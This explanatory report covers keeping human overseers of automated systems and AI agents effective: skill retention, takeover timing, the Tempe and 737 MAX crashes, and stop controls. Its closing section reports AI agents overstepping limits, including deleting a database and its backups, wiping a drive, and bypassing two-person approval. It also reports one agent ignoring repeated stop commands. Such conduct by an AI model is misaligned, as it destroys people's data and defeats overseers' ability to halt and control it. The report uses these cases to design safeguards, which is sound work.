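China has gone further than most countries in regulating emotional dependence on AI. Its measures on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services offered to the public in China that imitate a human personality and communication style and interact emotionally with users.

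Under the draft, providers could not design a service to replace human contact or make users dependent. They had to make clear that the user was talking to an AI, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They also had to watch for signs of dependence or extreme emotion and respond to them. If a user spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation. Providers also had to give notice before withdrawing a service. The final text takes precedence wherever it differs.

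Under the draft's wording, most workplace tools would fall outside the rules. A system built only for a company's own staff is not available to the public, and a coding agent that only works on code does not offer emotional interaction. A general assistant that anyone can subscribe to is less clear, because the same product may both write reports and comfort its users. The rules could also apply to an AI "colleague" with a name, a voice and a personality if its maker sells it to the public. An employer in China that uses such a product should check how the final measures define their scope.

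Employers elsewhere could adopt some of these requirements voluntarily. The two-hour reminder comes too late for someone monitoring a live system, because their attention may decline within the first half hour. An easy way to leave is more useful, as long as it still works when the system produces a reason to stay.

### When support from AI helps

A ban on personal conversations with AI would take away something that helps some workers. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than writing a journal. People benefited mainly because they felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, and another study found that texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than AI did. AI therefore seems useful for momentary comfort but is a poor replacement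 for company.

In Hadley and Wright's survey, one manager said that AI "makes me feel heard and important". Hadley thinks AI can be very good at helping someone work out how to handle a conflict or at raising their morale when they feel unprepared. Someone who reviews violent material alone at night may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Moderators who doubt that their employer's counselling is confidential might also find it easier to talk to software. But if the employer can read those conversations, the software is no more private than the counsellor, and staff need to know that before they use it.

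The risk to oversight is greatest when overseers rely for comfort on the same system they have to correct or switch off. An employer can separate the two roles by offering a support tool that has no connection to the agents under supervision, with a human counsellor available through the same service. Overseers can then shut down an agent without losing their source of support.

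## Keeping the skills needed to intervene

An overseer who is willing to stop an AI agent may be unable to finish its work. If a coding agent stops halfway through moving a customer database, for example, somebody has to repair the database by hand. If the agent has done all such work for a year, the overseer may have forgotten how, and a newer colleague may never have learned.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

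*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes the skills operators need to intervene, with examples from process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to people, including the rare emergencies the machine cannot handle. But operators learned how the plant behaved and stayed in practice by doing the routine work. They therefore face the hardest cases with less preparation than they had before automation.

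An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for some years may overshoot too, and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction. A person usually takes over after something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal even though their skill has declined.

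Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

The argument for keeping these skills applies only where a person has to take over. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An agent that sorts invoices can stay off over a weekend, so its overseer needs less skill than a pilot, who cannot stop an aircraft in the air. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says the company should not build the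 plant.

### How overseeing agents could weaken judgement

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent gathers evidence, compares options and revises the work, so its overseer does less of each. But the overseer needs the same abilities to judge whether the agent is right. An overseer could therefore forget how to do the work, as Bainbridge's plant operators could, and also how to tell good work from bad. Even experts are at risk when an agent takes them slightly outside their field, such as when a developer supervises code in an unfamiliar language.

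This is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI for their own work. The brain recordings of essay writers it cites are weak evidence of lost skill. People who used a language model were doing less of the writing, and a recording made during assisted work can't show what someone could do alone the next day. The study was also small, with 54 participants, and only 18 returned for a final session in which former users of the model wrote without it.

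### Doctors working without AI

A better test compares people's unaided performance before and after they start using AI. Researchers have done this with colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. In colonoscopies done with the software off, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in roughly the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

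The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes one more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas, so they could not check whether doctors in busier clinics had hurried.

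The results with the software switched on give another reason for doubt. With it on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant. Such software usually raises detection, by 8.1 points on average in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Forgetting how to search unaided would not explain a low rate with the software running. The doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas.

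*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no higher than their first.

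This weakens the case for lasting deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the study, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore wear off once people return to working without AI. That would not help an overseer who normally works with AI and suddenly has to work without it.

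Japanese doctors who were still using the software also kept their skills. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where only half of the examination units had the software. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. As in Norway, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

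In both the Polish and Japanese studies, doctors still did about half of the procedures without software. An overseer who has let an agent write all their code for a year has had far less practice, so these studies may understate how much skill that person would lose.

### What pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They still handled the controls well, but their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

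*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. Even so, the 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator fairly accurately by hand, though they had trouble holding their speed in the busy climb after an abandoned approach.

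The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers then made instruments fail without the usual alerts. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

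Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that closely following what the automation does may preserve thinking skills. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on a correlation among 16 pilots. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much their skills had declined.

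Air France Flight 447 suffered a similar failure over the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

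The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. Automation had also left them few chances to practise in ordinary service. The aircraft's design contributed too, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and restarted when the nose came down, which could make the right response seem wrong.

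### Never learning the skill

Nobody had taught the co-pilots this skill, so they could not have lost it. The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters to employers because a refresher course may restore a lost skill, but a person who never learned it needs full training.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI prevents people from learning skills in the first place. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library that none of the programmers had used before. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. The programmers then took a quiz without AI.

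The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults), the skill an overseer needs when an agent's code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and they probably learned from working through those errors.

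Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

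The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model. Participants did not need the library for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they require even less participation, but the study did not test this. It gives no evidence that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

AI can help people learn as well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying scored higher on a test, and some of the gain remained a week later. The extra gain was about a quarter of what students without AI learned in the same session. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. Even so, the result is a good reason to control how beginners use AI instead of banning it.

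### Whether people will still need the skill

People may adapt to agents as they did to earlier tools. The Japanese results fit that view, at least for skilled doctors who kept doing much of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. None of the studies above followed overseers of AI agents long enough to show whether they adapt.

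The effects could also be small. The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people lose little or no skill while they keep practising. The pilots could still handle the controls, but they made serious mistakes when they had to navigate or diagnose a fault. An agent's overseer relies much more on that kind of thinking than on hand skills, so the pilots' ability to handle the controls is little reassurance for overseers.

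A more serious objection is that better models will make takeovers so rare that the skill no longer matters. Suppose an agent fails ten times a year and its overseer mishandles 20% of the failures, causing two bad outcomes a year. If a better model fails once a year and its out-of-practice overseer mishandles 40% of failures, the expected number of bad outcomes falls to 0.4 a year. People are safer overall, even though the overseer has become a worse safeguard.

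That reasoning fails if even one bad outcome is unacceptable, or if the employer gives the better model more dangerous work because a person is watching. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument after three decades and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. An employer can still let a skill lapse if the system can stop safely, or if a specialist elsewhere can take over in time.

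### A programme for keeping skills

Aviation has the most developed model for keeping such skills. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly under visual rules without passengers. The limit is six months for instrument flying, which demands more thinking. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in ordinary service when the workload was low, and to include hand flying in training. Since 2019 FAA rules have also required airline pilots to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall.

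An employer could adapt this model for people who oversee coding agents:

| In aviation | For the overseer of a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Fly by hand when the workload is low | Fix a small fault each week without AI |
| Check the flight computer's figures with a rough calculation | Predict what a change will affect before reading the agent's account |
| Practise stalls and false airspeed readings in a simulator | Restore a deleted database in a copy of the real system |
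| Regain recent practice before flying on instruments again | Pass an unaided test before taking over alone |

The employer should first list the interventions it expects and the skills each requires. To take over from a failed database agent, someone has to work out what the agent changed, restore the right backup and complete the move. Shen and Tamkin argue that understanding, reading and debugging code matter more for oversight than remembering syntax. An overseer can look up a forgotten command but may not have time to learn how the database works.

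The next step is to measure each skill without the AI, because good results with it are misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

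Someone also has to supervise any test of how well people work without AI. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

Ideally, the first test takes place before the employer introduces the AI, because otherwise the employer can't tell whether someone has lost a skill or never had it. Ordinary work is a poor test of one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a doctor would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived and another 800 after. A test using recorded cases with known answers would need far fewer cases, because a larger share of them can contain adenomas. Mengelkoch's participants had lost thinking skills after four months, so testing every three months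 is a sensible starting point.

Practice should concentrate on those thinking skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Neither paper tests a schedule. The person also has to make the decisions while practicing. Casner and colleagues think moving the controls as the flight computer directs is probably not enough to maintain pilots' instrument skills. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it.

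People need a simulator to practise for rare failures. A very simple one will do if it only has to teach how a process behaves, but people who must react quickly and accurately need an expensive, realistic one. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. The exercises also need to vary. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's tests than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A coding team could have a colleague secretly choose a different fault for each exercise.

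Beginners need protection from the start, because AI can hide what they haven't learned. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on detection software, which would conceal poor skills until it was removed. The Norwegian results partly support this concern, since the less experienced doctors did better with the software but showed no lasting improvement once it was gone. New programmers could write and debug their first few pieces of work alone, then use AI for explanations, and supervise an agent only after passing the unaided test. Their employer would have to accept slower work during that time.

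This programme costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely need to intervene.

### When practice is less safe than using AI

Unaided practice can also put a patient or passenger at risk. In the meta-analysis, detection software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 points. If a clinic with the same gain turned the software off for 10% of colonoscopies, it would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 1,000 patients.

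Now suppose that this practice prevents the whole six-point fall that the Polish centres recorded. The benefit appears only when the software is unavailable for other reasons. If u is the share of colonoscopies for which that happens, the clinic breaks even when:

0.10 × 8.1 = u × 6.0, so u = 0.135

On these figures, practising on patients without the software is worthwhile as preparation for a breakdown only if the software is unavailable for at least 13.5% of colonoscopies, which would be unusually often. It could still be worthwhile if it also made doctors better at noticing what the software misses, but none of these studies measured that.

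The 8.1-point figure may overstate the real loss. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra growths the software finds are very small adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths. In a national comparison reported by HMP Global Learning Network, the share of patients diagnosed with cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% to 0.11% once clinics used AI. That would be a large benefit if AI caused it, but other parts of patients' care may also have improved over the same period.

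The risk of practising without the software also depends on the doctor's experience. Experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable from the software, so they could probably work without it at little risk to patients. Less experienced doctors gained 7.6 points, and the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* also found a benefit for junior doctors. Turning off the software therefore puts patients at most risk when their doctor is inexperienced, although these doctors have the most need to learn.

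A clinic can reduce the risk of practising without AI by keeping the AI available as a backup. A trainee could search without the AI's markings while a senior doctor watches them on a second screen and points out anything the trainee misses. A radiologist could record their own reading of a scan before seeing the AI's. In an airliner, the second pilot monitors while the first flies by hand, and they can turn the autopilot back on if the workload rises. If no such backup is possible and the AI is clearly safer, people should practise on recordings or in a simulator and use the AI for real patients and passengers.

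## Making sure a person can stop the system or take over in time

An overseer who has kept their skills can still intervene too late. An employer can check for this before anyone starts work by adding up the time each step of an intervention takes and comparing the total with the time available before the hazard causes harm.

### Adding up the time

An intervention has five parts. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and carry it out. The system then needs time to reach a safe state. The intervention works only if:

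t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_safe < T

T is the time from the first sign of the problem until the harm happens.

Researchers who study automated cars usually measure the first four parts together as takeover time. This runs from the warning, or the first sight of the hazard, until the person takes control from the automated system by braking, steering or pressing a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

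Employers can make use of some of that variation. People holding a phone or other device took 3.61 seconds on average, compared with 2.54 seconds for people with free hands. Within experiments, people responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, and about a second sooner the second time they had to take over. Employers can provide a loud alarm and a rehearsal at little cost.

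If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), the car covers about 75 metres before braking begins. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another 55 metres and 4 seconds. The car therefore needs about 130 metres and almost 7 seconds to stop, and more than half of that time comes after the driver starts braking.

Experimenters often warn the driver 7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used this warning at 100 km/h in a simulator, where participants had to break off a memory task to take over. At that speed the car travels 194 metres in 7 seconds, so a driver with an average takeover time stops with 64 metres to spare. A driver who needs more than 5 seconds hits the obstacle unless they can steer round it. On a wet road, where the car might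 brake at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 3.5 seconds.

The average time can be within these limits even when some people exceed them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a few drivers typically take much longer than the rest to take over. In one experiment they describe, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in seven would have needed more than 5 seconds.

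Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long a driver will need to take over and then adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times gave drivers an average of 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 seconds a takeover took. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

Most of these results come from simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. In 1,143 real takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, drivers took an average of only 1.14 seconds to respond. Those drivers were probably paid to watch the car, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a distracted person would respond.

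### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 72 km/h when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

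The car detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, partly to reduce false alarms. The system relied on the operator, Vasquez, to act instead, even though these were the emergencies that left the least time to react.

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

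The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. With an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, such an operator would have had a reasonable chance of responding in time, but no guarantee. Most people in the takeover experiments also had a warning, but the car gave Vasquez none in time to be useful.

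Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and needing only one person per car allowed the company to run more cars. But the operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague who might spot a hazard or notice that the operator had stopped watching.

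Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so they had good reason to suspect a wider problem. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody had reprimanded her, and she had received a reward for her performance.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had not recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it, and that the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators had contributed to the crash.

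Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that ordinary automatic braking would have protected Herzberg better than a lone operator did.

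By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second person and Volvo's braking. It also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the system in Tempe, which failed to act, the automation in two airliners acted wrongly and the pilots could not overcome it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. All 346 people on board died, including the pilots supervising the automation (details in Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*).

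Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. They had a function called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On each flight one sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it, if necessary by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed four seconds for this response. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

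The false reading also set off other warnings, so the crews had to deal with much more than one unexpected movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the Ethiopian cockpit. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Each alert may have its own checklist, so the crew first has to work out which problem is causing the others. In terms of the sum above, Boeing had allowed time for pilots to act but had badly underestimated how long they would need to understand what was wrong.

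FAA guidance had allowed that mistake. It let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but didn't clearly tell manufacturers how to account for multiple alerts, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure, as Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* (2019).

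Boeing's view has some support. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and a safeguard that works for one crew may still be too demanding for another.

The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but this did not make the aircraft safe. It was already flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand, and the aircraft stayed tilted towards the ground.

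### When the overseer takes the blame

Prosecutors in Arizona declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

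When a system fails, the person nearest to it can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and an indirect one misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the recurring blockage that started the accident. Early newspaper reports still blamed human error, meaning the operators' and not that of the people who had designed the control room.

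The concept fits the 737 MAX pilots better than it fits Vasquez. She had a way to prevent the crash and did not keep watch, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible. But *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The criminal case held only her responsible, even though Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had then removed the colleague and the automatic braking that would have made her lapse less dangerous.

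Such blame can harm the overseer psychologically as well as being unjust. The overseer may have watched someone die, and then be told by the police, the press and perhaps their employer that they caused it. Vasquez waited more than five years between the crash and her sentence. Elish studied accidents and press coverage, not the mental health of the people involved, so we don't know how often such blame causes lasting illness. The harm closely resembles the moral injury that red-teamers can suffer.

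An employer can reduce this risk before an accident by writing down how much time each hazard allows and how long an overseer needs to step in. If the overseer needs more time than the hazard allows, preventing that harm cannot be the overseer's job. After an accident, the overseer needs counselling and a lawyer who does not also represent the company. The employer should keep the logs and not name an individual as the cause before investigators have examined the design, the staffing and the workload.

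### Monitoring drivers and robotaxis

Many cars now check whether the driver supervising them is paying attention. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires distraction warnings in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down for more than 3.5 seconds. United Nations Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with both steering and speed, requires increasingly insistent warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself.

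A warning after 3.5 seconds would probably have come too late to save Herzberg on its own. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, so the alarm would have sounded with 2.5 seconds left. On the NTSB's figures, full braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact, so Vasquez would have had less than half a second to look up and react. But the alarm would have sounded many times earlier in the trip, and might have broken the habit of looking down.

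Someone other than the driver should also receive these alarms, because an alarm that only wakes the driver, as reportedly happened in San Francisco, leaves the same tired person in charge. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Such a camera can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether they are thinking about the road.

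Robotaxi companies have changed what the person supervising the car can do. A monitor in a Tesla robotaxi who has only a stop switch can decide faster than a driver, because the monitor only has to decide whether to stop. But stopping is not always safe, for instance on a railway crossing or in front of a lorry, and a monitor without a steering wheel has no other option.

A remote assistant is even slower to respond, because they may be helping another car when the problem starts and then have to work out the scene from video. They cannot react in time to protect a pedestrian who is three seconds away, so the car has to make itself safe first and then ask for help. Pony.ai's cars did this in the Beijing hailstorm.

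Even then, a car that waits for an answer can become a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said that its cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were late. A company that relies on remote assistants should therefore plan to have enough of them for the worst hour it can foresee, and decide what a car will do if nobody replies.

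### Stopping a software agent

Software agents can do damage as quickly as cars. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of them, the system was highly autonomous. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An overseer who glances at an agent every five minutes would have a 3% chance of looking during those nine seconds, and would still have to understand what they saw.

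In another 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or hand over to a person and failed. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It carried on until she reached her computer and ended the process, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. An agent can ignore a message telling it to stop, so the stop control needs to work outside the conversation, by ending the process and withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys. The overseer needs to be able to reach the control from anywhere. Someone should test it regularly and record how many seconds it takes.

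People hesitate to stop a system if a false alarm will count against them. If an unnecessary stop wastes 20 minutes and a missed fault wastes two eight-hour working days, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%. An overseer could then be wrong 47 times out of 48 and still be making sensible decisions. A manager who criticises each false alarm will teach people to wait until they are sure. After the Tempe crash, Uber allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. An employer could go further and let any overseer stop an agent at once and explain afterwards.

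**A safe state.** An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. The Ethiopian pilots faced a similar problem when they cut off the motor and the tail stayed where it was. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the work into small steps that either finish completely or change nothing. The overseer then needs one control that stops the agent after its current step and another that stops it immediately, much like the separate stops on an industrial robot. Both should cancel anything still in the queue. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it, and stopping the software did not recall the technicians already on the road.

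Wang and colleagues also found that people often had to choose between letting a system run freely and shutting it down. A read-only mode would give them a middle option, in which the agent could still help them find out what had gone wrong but could not change anything.

**Reversible actions.** If deleted files go to a holding area for 30 days, the overseer has 30 days to notice a mistake and restore them. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes likewise gives the overseer time to cancel them. Engineers have to build in these delays beforehand. One agent that was asked to clear a project's cache deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Backups should be stored where the agent's account cannot reach them. Some actions, such as sending private records to a stranger, cannot be reversed however the system is designed.

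**Spending and access limits.** These limits cap the damage an agent can do before anyone responds:

largest loss = rate of damage × time until the agent stops

If an agent can issue refunds of up to €50 and no more than 20 an hour, and its overseer may take up to two hours to notice a fault and stop it, it can lose at most €2,000. If that is too much, the employer can lower the limit or check more often. The limits have to be set in the account's permissions. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds used an access key the company had issued for managing web domains, and nobody had noticed that the key also allowed deletion. Access should also expire when a task ends, because people forget to withdraw it.

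**A second person for irreversible steps.** A rule that two people must approve a change works only if an AI agent can't stand in for either of them. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a fault, which let it bypass the usual approval by two people. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Approval should come from accounts that no agent can use. The second person should also form their own view before hearing the first person's.

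Employers need a rehearsed plan for working without the AI, because people will hesitate to stop an agent if nobody knows how to continue without it. They also need the plan for when a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model. Suppose agents answer 400 customer requests a day and the four people who supervise them can answer 160 by hand. The employer has to decide in advance which 240 can wait, who will tell the customers, and where staff will find the information that the agents normally look up. Switching the agents off for half a day every few months would test the plan and give people some of the practice they need to keep their skills. The plan should also name who can restart the agents and what that person has to check first.

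### When nobody can be fast enough

As Bainbridge advised for industrial plants, automatic protection has to act first if even an alert person would often be too slow. The employer should judge this by the slowest people who might be on duty, at the end of a shift, and not by the average. It should also take into account how long the system actually takes to reach a safe state.

| Problem | Time a person has | What should act first |
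|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of a car, as in Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds | Automatic braking, with an alert driver as a second safeguard |
| An agent starts deleting a database | About 9 seconds | Permissions that block the deletion |
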